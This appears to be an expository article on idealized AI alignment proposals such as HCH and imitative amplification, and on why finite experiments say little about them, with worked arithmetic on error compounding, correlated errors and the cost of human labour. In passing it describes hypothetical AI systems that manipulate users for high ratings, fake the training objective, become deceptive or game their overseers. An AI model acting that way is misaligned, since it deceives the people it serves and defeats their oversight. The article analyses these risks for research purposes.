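# Why idealized alignment proposals resisted experimental testing

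## The idealized proposals and how they define good behavior

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Developers train most such systems on a signal such as a score, a label, or an example to copy. Between about 2012 and 2020, a handful of researchers proposed instead to define good behavior as whatever an ideal human process would arrive at. They chose processes that nobody can run: a person who thinks for as long as they like at an unlimited computer, an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, or a model that imitates a person without a single error. These idealized proposals drew a great deal of argument but few experiments, and no published experiment ran one in full on the hard, open-ended tasks its author had in mind.

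### Why anyone would define a target this way

People cannot write down what they want. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind most of these proposals, makes this argument in *Indirect decision theory*, an essay that survives on the wiki Arbital. His preferences could probably take the form of a utility function U, which gives every possible world a number for how good it is. But U is unlikely to have a simple description, and if it has one, Christiano doesn't know it. The essay therefore defines U(w) indirectly, as how good Christiano would judge the world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. Anyone can state this definition without knowing what the reflection would conclude.

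The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. In the usual version, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes, builders direct the AI toward what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions instead of giving it a list of values. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* applies the same idea to machine design. If a function J returned the right answer to any question, a builder could have the machine compute J("What should the machine do?") and act on the answer. The answer wouldn't need to be the best possible one, because people could ask a very good machine to design a better successor.

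*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article on alignment in the journal Distill, gives a practical reason to aim at human judgment rather than at goodness itself. Philosophers dispute whether some actions are objectively good, regardless of what people think of them, and the article does not take a side. It argues that nobody can yet train a system on objective goodness either way, but developers can at least gather data on what people think is good.

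Human judgment as it stands is also limited, because people cannot judge work beyond their ability. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can check the labels on photographs. Neither can evaluate an economic policy or the design of a transit system, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to tell a good answer from a bad one. One could wait to see how the economy does, but a system that gets feedback only once every several years will learn very little.

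In practice, developers choose a measurable proxy for good behavior, and the proxy becomes unreliable when a system is optimized for it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which tracks long-term benefit to society reasonably well when no system is trained to maximize it. A capable system that is trained to do so may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

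An ideal human process could avoid both problems. The standard is still a human one, so nobody has to write it down, and the human applying it is no longer limited to an afternoon and an ordinary memory. According to Arbital's essay, the process can be less ideal than one might fear. If the AI uses the reflecting person's judgment to choose between actions, that person needs to be only as wise as the AI. The person might miss some wonderful consequence of an action, but if the AI can't foresee that people would be glad of it, that consequence couldn't have guided the AI's choice anyway.

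### A person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, posted on the blog Ordinary Ideas on April 21, 2012, Christiano (2012) tried to define "after idealized reflection" exactly. Christiano then summarized the post on the forum LessWrong, where a long discussion followed. *formalizing value extrapolation* (Christiano, 2012), also on LessWrong, explains how the parts fit together.

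The construction starts from brain scans of one person. H is a mathematical model of that person, defined as the result of a brute-force search for a model that explains the scans. T is an idealized computer with no limits on memory or running time; Christiano suggests that a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do. H works at T's keyboard and can build a pleasant place to live, create a community of other simulated people for company and help, and spend as long as it takes working out what would be good. The process ends by outputting a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

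A single number can serve as the AI's goal, even though a fixed computation has a fixed result, because the people inside the computation can simulate worlds like ours, including the AI, and make the number depend on what the AI does. For example, they can reward it for replacing itself with a better-designed successor. The AI never has to run the computation, but it does have to reason about the result. Similarly, a person can be fairly sure, without simulating anyone, that simulated humans would not reward torture. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a later essay critical of the idea, compares the goal to "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100", which names an exact number even though nobody will count the primes.

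Christiano calls this proposal inadequate as an answer to AI control, and claims only that it was the first precise goal Christiano knew of that doesn't obviously lead to terrible results when an AI pursues it without restrictions. According to the LessWrong summary, the proposal is useful because its precision lets people make precise objections, and people did make them.

Some objections concerned the person in the box. A lone human with godlike computing power might go mad, retreat into pleasures and never get around to the question, or drift into values that nobody outside would endorse. Christiano answered part of this by saying that one of the first things H would do is arrange good surroundings and company. He granted that H's values might still change, partly because H would soon work out that the situation was hypothetical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticizes the brain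 model instead. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but knowing what hunger is like is part of why people care about the hungry. Whoever decides what goes into the model is therefore making moral decisions that the method was supposed to leave to H.

A more serious objection applies even if the definition is perfect. One commenter proposed replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition would then begin by searching every possible scan until one matched the code. It would specify exactly the same human, and so the same goal, but an AI could learn nothing from it about what that human wants. The commenter doubted that raw scans would be much better for an AI of modest power. Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the understanding people already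 have of one another, or simply ask them. He may be right, but the proposal then depends on how well some future AI reasons about an enormous computation, and nobody in 2012 had such an AI to examine.

### An endless tree of people

Four years later, Christiano proposed a tidier ideal that replaces the single long-lived thinker with many short-lived ones. *Humans Consulting HCH*, which Christiano posted on January 29, 2016, and reposted on LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH," so the acronym contains itself, as the machine's definition does. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise account then available of a person's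 "enlightened judgment," while acknowledging that it had plenty of problems.

An invented case makes the tree easier to picture. Hugh gets the question "Does this trial support the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks?" along with two hundred pages of trial documents. The trial gave the drug to 1,000 patients and a dummy pill to another 1,000. Hugh doesn't read the two hundred pages. He sends three questions to the machine:

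- Did the two groups start out alike?
- Is the difference in heart attacks larger than chance would explain?
- Could patients who left the trial have changed the result?

Each question goes to a fresh copy of Hugh, who can look up any information the question requires. The copy with the first question finds nothing wrong. The copy with the second asks a copy below for the counts, which are 40 heart attacks on the drug and 60 on the dummy pill. It calculates a difference of 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though only just. The copy with the third question learns from the level below that 70 patients left the drug group and 20 left the other, and that the researchers did not count heart attacks among those who left. It reports that the drug group has 50 more patients with unknown outcomes than the other group, while the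 whole benefit is 20 fewer heart attacks. At the top, Hugh combines the three answers and replies that the trial weakly supports the claim and that someone should trace the missing patients.

No copy in the tree worked for more than a few minutes, yet the answer is better than Hugh would have produced alone in a few minutes. But if Hugh at the top had not thought to ask about patients who left, no copy further down would have raised the issue, since each one sees only its own small question. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking in general can be divided up this way, and researchers later tested it with groups of people.

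In the comments under the LessWrong version, a reader called cousin_it proposed fixed limits for the tree: ten levels, ten questions per person, and one day of thought each. A full tree of that size holds about 1.1 billion people, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could do something like go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was also less optimistic, pointing out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, noted that HCH is a family of ideals, since the definition doesn't specify which human to use or how long each copy gets to think.

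Christiano knew that nobody could build HCH and described three versions that somebody could:

- HCH<sup>P</sup> uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>.
- max-HCH<sup>A</sup> uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, one that learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Its answer is whatever A produces when trying to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCH<sup>A</sup>.
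- HCH<sup>market</sup> uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on what a person will say after consulting that same market.

In HCH<sup>P</sup>, P has to predict a real person with a real assistant at hand, rather than HCH itself. A developer can sit such a person down and record what they say, which nobody can do with HCH. Christiano expected HCH<sup>P</sup> to predict less well than a direct prediction of HCH would, and accepted this in exchange for something people could implement.

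None of the three proposals can be more capable than the algorithm or market inside it. It was an open question whether they could be as capable, and Christiano guessed that max-HCH<sup>A</sup> probably could and the other two probably could not. Even with better algorithms, the more guarded the person is about what they ask and which answers they trust, the more likely the system is to reflect their interests, but the less it can do.

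### A model that imitates perfectly

The third ideal connects the tree to ordinary machine learning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. "Amp" stands for amplification, because the human and model together should do better than either would alone. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

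Follow it round by round, and suppose for now that the imitation is perfect.

1. The first model, M₀, knows nothing and gives useless answers. A person with access to M₀ does about as well as a person alone.
2. M₁ learns to imitate that person. It now answers as Hugh would with no help.
3. M₂ learns to imitate Hugh with access to M₁. That is Hugh consulting copies of himself who work alone, a tree of two levels.
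4. M₃ imitates Hugh with access to M₂, a tree of three levels, and each further round adds another.

In the drug trial, M₁ can already look up how many patients left each group. M₂ can work out whether their leaving might have changed the result, because that takes only lookups and a little thought. M₃ can answer the question about the trial as a whole. Further rounds don't change that answer, since M₄ would be imitating Hugh as he puts together the same three answers. If every question runs out of subquestions at some depth, every answer eventually stops changing, and the process arrives at a model for which M = Amp(M). Mathematicians call such a model a fixed point of Amp, because applying Amp to it returns the same model. The equation means that M answers every question just as a human with access to M would, which is the definition of HCH.

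The equation Amp(M) = M can have more than one solution. If Hugh passes a question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, Amp(M) equals M on that question for any M, so the equation allows any answer. cousin_it raised a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again. A model that always gave that answer would also satisfy the equation. Christiano conceded that HCH has no unique definition unless the chains of questions end, and said that ruling out the bad solutions takes work and that nobody should expect the method to do it by magic. The usual remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions that are in some sense smaller than the one he was given, a rule of behavior that people have to be taught.

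The other condition is perfect imitation. Hubinger notes in a footnote that the process reaches HCH in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. No real run meets any of these requirements.

Christiano and colleagues had described the aim more loosely in 2018. In their version, a model X starts out answering at random, a human expert coordinates several copies of it, and X keeps learning from the combined team. If all goes well, they write, the result "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. The tree is used only in training. The finished model answers in a single step and may reach its answer in a way that looks nothing like Hugh's subquestions. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the human's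 place.

### Eleven proposals compared by argument

By 2020 there were enough proposals, and enough ways of combining them, that somebody needed to compare them. In May of that year, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, evaluated eleven proposals using the same four questions.

Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a model optimized for the training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that is actually trying to meet that objective, rather than one that has picked up another goal or learned to fake the right one. The last two questions divide what researchers had been calling competitiveness. Training competitiveness is about whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is about whether the finished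 system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

For imitative amplification, outer alignment and performance competitiveness become questions about whether HCH, a giant tree of people, is safe and can solve hard problems. Hubinger leans toward thinking it could be made safe, because the tree contains only people and its designers control what those people do, though some of them might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. The tree could solve hard problems if people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones, but not if some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. Inner alignment depends on whether a person with access to an earlier version of the model and tools for looking inside it would notice the new version becoming deceptive. Training competitiveness depends partly on how efficiently a model can learn from imitating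 human language.

Hubinger answers these questions by reasoning, without experiments, and often concludes that a question is open. He also warns that his descriptions are one reading of each approach, which its inventors might not endorse. Assessing each proposal this way requires an account of where training would lead if it worked perfectly, and the eleven proposals differ a good deal in that account.

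| Proposal | Where perfect training would lead |
|---|---|
| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | HCH |
| Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | HCH |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective | HCH, if the designers gradually shift all the weight to imitation |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | HCH, if they do the same |
| Approval-based amplification | A tree of people alternating with models that seek their approval |
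| Recursive reward modeling | A tree of people alternating with models trained on learned rewards |
| Debate with transparency tools | The best possible play in front of a human judge |
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Whatever behavior wins in the training environment |
| Microscope AI | A perfect predictor, which people study to learn what it has learned |
| STEM AI | The best solver of science and engineering problems, with no knowledge of people |
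| Narrow reward modeling | An agent that pursues a reward learned from human feedback in one domain |

(Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger also adds to several of the others, means training the model to lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that it does something catastrophic.)

The first four proposals rely fully on an ideal human process, though two of them do so only if their designers choose to steer toward it. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling rely on one in part. Their trees include people, but a model separates each person from the next and may have learned to game the person it answers to. Hubinger finds it hard to say what such a tree would do. Approval-based amplification can return to HCH if the human first decides what they would have said, then scores the model only on how close it came.

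Debate instead idealizes the debaters. Two copies of a model argue opposite sides before an ordinary human judge, but nobody can run perfect debaters. Hubinger cites a proof that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other could convince a judge with limited computing power of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes nearly every problem of practical interest. He then adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, and he leaves it as a "very open question" whether honest argument is the winning strategy before a human judge.

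The last four proposals don't define good behavior through an ideal human process. STEM AI is the furthest from doing so, since its whole case for safety is that the AI never models people. Narrow reward modeling does use human feedback, but it comes from people as they are, without a tree or extra time to think.

The two imitative proposals at the top of the table get the same marks for outer alignment and performance because both lead to HCH. They differ in how an overseer checks the model, but this difference disappears in the limit. Hubinger notes that the limit assumes an infinite range of training examples, which is unattainable, and that the two methods could behave quite differently with a finite supply.

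## What a finite experiment can show about an infinite process

Nobody can check HCH's answers because nobody can run it. Experimenters can only run something smaller, such as a tree with a few levels or a model after a few rounds of training, and extrapolate to the ideal. How much they can infer depends on what they want to establish, because "the proposal works" combines several claims.

### Four claims

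Someone who proposes imitative amplification needs all of these to be true:

- HCH gives good answers, which serve the person asking and don't manipulate or harm anyone.
- HCH is capable enough to answer the hard questions people want advanced AI for.
- Training brings a model closer to HCH.
- The models along the way are safe, even though none of them is HCH.

A tree of people who answer "I don't know" to every difficult question is harmless but useless. If the people in a tree convince themselves of a terrible plan, a perfect imitation of the tree will recommend it. Harmlessness, usefulness and accurate imitation therefore each need separate evidence.

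Whether HCH gives good answers is the hardest property to observe, because HCH is also the standard for judging them. In the post that defines HCH, Paul Christiano hopes that the buildable versions will match a person's enlightened judgment, and he suggests HCH itself as the judge. An experimenter can still test whether cooperation survives when cooperative people work in long chains, for example by planting a saboteur or a misleading argument in the group and seeing how far the damage spreads. In a long written exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a bureaucracy whose members each see a sliver of the work can carry out a plan that none of them understands, so even well-meaning members wouldn't know to stop a harmful one. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but he hoped to combine people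 in ways that never set off a search for harmful plans. A small experiment is a poor test of this, since somebody in a group of twenty can usually follow the whole plan.

Capability is easier to test. An experimenter can give trees of one, two and three levels a question that no member could answer in the time allowed, and see whether the deeper trees get further. Yudkowsky proposed a hard case in which each copy of a person starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the question was by experiment. Inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky predicted different results, and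 test those.

An experimenter can directly measure how close training comes to its target in each round by recording how a person with access to the current model answers some new questions, then checking how often the next model gives the same answers. But a small gap in round three doesn't show how close later rounds will come to their targets, and reaching HCH would take infinitely many rounds.

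That leaves the safety of the models along the way, which the proposal can't establish by assuming perfect imitation. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he didn't find perfect imitation plausible and wasn't relying on it. Yudkowsky replied that a great deal then depends on how the imitation is imperfect. A copy of Christiano that is slightly less intelligent, and otherwise the same, is probably about as trustworthy as Christiano. A model that merely passes for human in conversation could have any flaw that people can't detect, yet it might get the same score as the copy on a set of test questions.

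The alternative is to search for questions that make the system misbehave, and Christiano estimated how large a search is feasible. One person writing a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten people produce two million, and if they aim at likely weak spots, he thought they could cover the equivalent of 100 million random questions. If they find no failures, the usual statistical rule puts the failure rate below 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. The ten-level tree that cousin_it proposed has 1.1 billion members, so even if its questions resemble the test questions, a single run could still contain about 33 failures. Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on 10<sup>8</sup> questions without an attack among them, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10<sup>30</sup>.

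### Why small trees settle so little

If twenty people each spend an hour on a problem, splitting it up as HCH would, and fail, the problem may be impossible to split, or there may have been too few people, too little time, or bad instructions. Only the first explanation counts against factored cognition, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the others. Success would show that this problem could be split among twenty people, but it would reveal little about the dangers of a large tree, such as accumulating errors and plans that nobody can see whole, because those dangers hardly arise at that size.

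Rafael Harth wrote a series of posts formalizing factored cognition. He asked Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, whether amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate, say, people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah said yes. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage it without additional tricks, and he doubted that Ought, a research organization that spent several years on factored cognition, expected it either. From early on, Ought's researchers had discussed ways to get larger trees of subquestions, such as automating the splitting or storing answers for reuse.

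Shah had in mind a two-way tree with a hundred levels, which has about 10<sup>30</sup> members. If each round of training copied the previous system perfectly, 99 rounds would be enough to reach that size, and he guessed that imperfect copying might multiply the effort by a hundred. At that scale, or even with a billion people, he didn't expect the reasoning to look like anything one person does, because something closer to brute force, trying vast numbers of possibilities, becomes practical. This is a fair reason not to give up when twenty people fail, but also a reason to discount their success. If large trees work by methods that small trees can't use, a small tree's results are weak evidence of what a large one can do.

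Shah also remarked that Ought had tended to choose experiments whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would imply that factored cognition doesn't work. Suppose a researcher gives factored cognition even odds of working, and an ambitious experiment with a few dozen people has a 20% chance of success if it works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Success would raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 80%, but failure would lower it only to 46%. Most such experiments would fail, so the researcher would seldom learn much from them.

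Readers disagreed about what Ought's results showed. The forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* reports that Ought's failed attempts had made many people pessimistic about factored cognition. It questions whether this counts against iterated amplification, since Ought insisted on subproblems that people could finish quickly, and amplification doesn't strictly require that. This is correct, but someone could make a similar point after any failure, because HCH has no fixed human, time limit or set of instructions. A series of experiments would be harder to explain away. If people kept getting stuck at the same place each time their time was doubled, the explanation that the tree was too small would become less believable with each doubling.

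### How errors multiply

A seven-level tree in which each person asks two others has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 nodes. If each node independently gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, and any wrong answer ruins the final one, the tree is right with probability 0.99<sup>127</sup>, or about 28%. A three-level tree has only seven nodes and, with the same error rate, is right about 93% of the time, so an experimenter who stopped at three levels would have seen little sign of the problem.

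Assuming that every error makes the final answer wrong is pessimistic, because a person who gets a strange answer from below may notice and ask again. If people catch nine in ten of the errors made directly below them, the tree is right about 87% of the time. But they can only catch errors that look wrong given the little that each of them sees.

The standard remedy in computing is redundancy. If three people work at each node and the majority decides the answer, the node fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.0003. The whole tree is then right about 96% of the time.

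Redundancy stays cheap for much larger tasks, as long as errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep asking a language model for answers to a step until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, a task of s steps comes out with no errors with probability

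(1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>−s</sup>.

At a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of five votes gives the tree of 1.1 billion people an 89% chance of making no errors. A lead of six raises that to 99.9% and takes about six answers per node. Meyerson and colleagues tried the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, made all of them correctly with a lead of three votes.

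That is a remarkable result, but the conditions were very favorable. The experimenters chose the steps in advance and put the strategy in every prompt, and each step had exactly one right answer, so they could count votes by checking for exact matches. Most importantly, the model's mistakes were close to random. When the team ran it twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. The model also repeatedly got some steps wrong, though the team found that throwing out overlong or badly formatted answers removed many of these errors.

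Christiano had worked on this problem in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. The goal was to take an agent that usually behaves well and build a group of such agents that behaves well more often. He started from the premise that each round of amplification makes reliability worse. If a decision depends on ten helpers and each has a 1% chance of going bad, the group goes bad about 10% of the time. His scheme takes three agents, lets them talk, has each propose an action, and then picks at random among the proposals with the most approval. The chance that two of the three are bad is small enough to neglect. If one is bad, the scheme helps only if the two good agents can recognize a good proposal more often than chance.

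This is harder with open-ended questions than with the Hanoi puzzle. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, put to agents who each pick an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on which one to support, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. The agents also need to be about equally able, since a bad agent much cleverer than the others can sway the decision. Arguing also takes time that the agents could have spent thinking.

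So the group becomes more reliable and less capable, while ordinary amplification does the reverse. Suppose one round of amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while one round of reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the error rate by R. Cancelling the extra errors takes log R′/log R rounds of the second procedure, so the two together make progress if

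Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Christiano called this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing," and wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach. In principle an experimenter could estimate all four quantities with small groups, but they might not stay the same in large ones.

The more serious difficulty is that copies of one person don't err independently. If a clever argument fools Hugh, it fools all ten copies who read it. Voting also makes matters worse when each copy is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Statisticians measure the dependence between answers by ρ, the correlation between whether one is right and whether another is. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that N correlated answers are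 equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred answers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of answers is equivalent to more than ten. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same ceiling from the variance of the vote, which never falls below p(1 − p)ρ however many agents vote, where p is each agent's chance of being right.

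In a simple model of the 127-node tree, some errors affect every copy at a node at once, and the rest are independent. The share of errors that affect every copy is almost exactly ρ.

| Share of errors common to all copies | One answer per node | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% right | 96% | 100% |
| One in ten | 28% | 85% | 88% |
| Half | 28% | 52% | 53% |
| All | 28% | 28% | 28% |

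Studies of language models provide some evidence about which row is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and harder questions explained little of it.

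*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model at 90.5%. Weaker models account for some of that shortfall, but independent errors would have largely cancelled out.

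Voting does help on other tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from sampling one model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Voting probably corrects slips but not misconceptions. A model that loses track of a disk or drops a digit will usually avoid the error on another try, while a model that misunderstands a statute will misunderstand it again.

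HCH is meant for questions where misconceptions are likely, and every copy of Hugh has the same misconceptions. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, and hoped to solve it by splitting questions into pieces too simple to mislead anyone. If that fails, a small test would be unlikely to reveal the damage. A shared error on one question in a thousand will probably not appear in a hundred questions, but it alone lowers the 127-node tree's reliability to 88%, no matter how many people vote.

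### Three ways to read HCH

Some of the confusion about evidence comes from people expecting different things from HCH. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher interested in how the field gains knowledge, distinguished three ways to read it. He first ruled out a fourth, which is to treat HCH as an explanation of some phenomenon, as a natural scientist might at first. That reading fails because nobody has any enlightened judgments to compare HCH with.

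One can read it as a philosophical abstraction, an attempt to define enlightened judgment precisely. The test is then whether it is simple and fits people's intuitions about clear cases. Shimi's example adapts an argument that Joe Collman made about debate. If Hugh is altruistic and someone asks him a trivial question, he might ignore it and describe a cure for a cancer instead, since that would do more good. Most people would expect an enlightened answer to address the question, so the definition seems to miss something, which a thought experiment was enough to show without any participants.

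HCH can be read as an intermediate alignment scheme, more definite than "whatever we would want on reflection" but less definite than a training method. On this reading, one assumes that HCH is what we want and asks how closely a real system can approximate it and what that would take. Shimi places Ought's experiments under this reading and warns against judging them by what they reveal about whether HCH is aligned, because that is their starting assumption. In terms of the four claims, the experiments bear on capability and hardly at all on whether the answers are good.

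The last reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like the abstract machines of computer science. If we replace the human with something mathematically definite, such as any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, we can prove what the tree can compute. Abram Demski used this approach to compare HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The results are theorems, so they need no experiment. But they apply to real people only as far as people resemble the algorithm, and Shimi thinks stating exactly what makes a human "reasonable" may be as hard as stating human values.

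An experiment is therefore most useful for the intermediate scheme. It could also test whether people behave as the theorems assume, for instance whether they reliably ask smaller questions than the ones they receive.

### Unreachable limits in other sciences

Defenders of idealized proposals can reply that respectable sciences routinely use unreachable limits, and nobody objects that they are untestable. Physicists model boiling water as if it contained infinitely many particles, and computer scientists reason about Turing machines, which have unlimited memory.

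Some limits are nonetheless misleading. Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) gives a geometrical example. If a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. Stretching it forever produces an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2, so anyone who used the cylinder to study the ellipsoids would get the wrong ratio for all of them. If a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) is lengthened instead, the ratio approaches 2, which matches the infinite cylinder. The limiting shape is the same in both cases, so we can only tell whether the limit can be trusted by examining the finite shapes.

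HCH can go wrong in a similar way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, each finite tree returns the useless reply from its bottom level, even though a model M that gives excellent answers would also satisfy the equation Amp(M) = M. Proving that some solution of the equation answers well would therefore provide no evidence about the trees that people can build.

Physicists usually have grounds for using an infinite limit to describe a finite system. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argued that such a limit is justified when large finite systems already show approximately the same behavior. Boiling and magnetism meet this condition, because at around 10<sup>23</sup> particles, a realistic number for an everyday object, the difference from the infinite case is negligible. But some systems approach the limit too slowly for this to help. Physicists also explain equilibrium by averaging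 over infinite time, and in some cases a finite average comes close only after far longer than any real measurement could last. A limit is therefore useful only if researchers know how quickly finite cases converge to it, or can at least bound the error at sizes they can reach.

The Turing machine passes this test easily. A program that halts has used only a finite amount of memory, so a real computer with that much memory gives the same answer. Similarly, an HCH tree whose questions run out after seven levels gives the same answer as an endless one. But programmers can often work out in advance how much memory a program needs, whereas nobody knows how many levels HCH would need to design a transit system, or whether the questions would ever run out.

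Without a theorem, one could try to measure the rate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) does this for a related problem, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which may then supervise one stronger still. It scores the supervisor and the supervised system as opponents in a game and fits curves for how their performance changes with general ability. Engels then uses the curves to calculate the chance that such a chain succeeds when the system at the top is 400 points stronger than the first supervisor on the Elo scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player is expected to score about ten points for each point the weaker one scores. The chance is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for catching hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game, and it falls further as the gap grows. These are estimates for four games with clear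 winners, and they depend on the fitted curves still holding. A similar curve for HCH would require people to answer hard questions in trees of several depths, and each additional level of a ten-way tree takes about ten times as many people.

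## The cost of human time, and what experiments with people found

Measuring how answers improve with depth takes real people, and the bill grows quickly. If each person asks *b* subquestions and the tree has *d* levels below the root, the number of people it needs is

1 + b + b² + … + b<sup>d</sup> = (b<sup>d+1</sup> − 1)/(b − 1).

With five subquestions per question and six levels, the tree needs 19,531 people. If each works for ten minutes, producing one answer takes about 3,255 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. In 2019 Ought paid the participants in its experiments $25 an hour. At that wage, five-way trees cost as follows.

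| Levels below the root | People | Hours | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | $25 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | $129 |
| 4 | 781 | 130 | $3,254 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 3,255 | $81,379 |
| 8 | 488,281 | 81,380 | $2.0 million |

An experiment needs more than one answer. A hundred questions at six levels would cost about $8.1 million, or three times that if three people worked at every node to catch each other's mistakes.

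### Caching and distillation

Nobody planned to have people work through the whole tree. One way to avoid it is caching, where software stores what a person did with a question and repeats it when the same question comes up again. Questions repeat more often if the software hides their contents. A person who sees only "What is the sum of [list 1]?" can reply "Add the first number to the sum of the rest," which works for any list. In 2018, Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a program called Affable to show how much human work this could save. After a person worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could evaluate every other expression by itself, including some whose evaluation never finishes.

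Questions about drug trials or film reviews seldom repeat exactly. Even a cache that answered nine out of ten questions would only cut the human time needed by a factor of ten. If each question splits into five subquestions, adding less than one and a half levels to the tree cancels that saving.

Distillation avoids the exponential growth because each round of training adds a level to the tree. One training example takes one person ten minutes, however large the tree that the model replaces. If 10,000 examples were enough for each round, the seven rounds needed to match a six-level tree would take about 11,700 hours, which is less than four full trees would take. After training, each answer would require almost no human time.

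The 10,000 is an assumption, and in 2019 the evidence for any such number was poor. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the team trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, to split up estimation questions such as how many cells an adult frog of a certain species has. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and only after the team put the data into a rigid format. The team also checked how performance grows with data. On small tasks of this kind, each halving of the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) multiplies the data needed by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, cutting the loss to an eighth takes a thousand times as many examples, all of which people have to write. Ought concluded that machine learning wasn't yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning, so people had to play every part.

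### Software first

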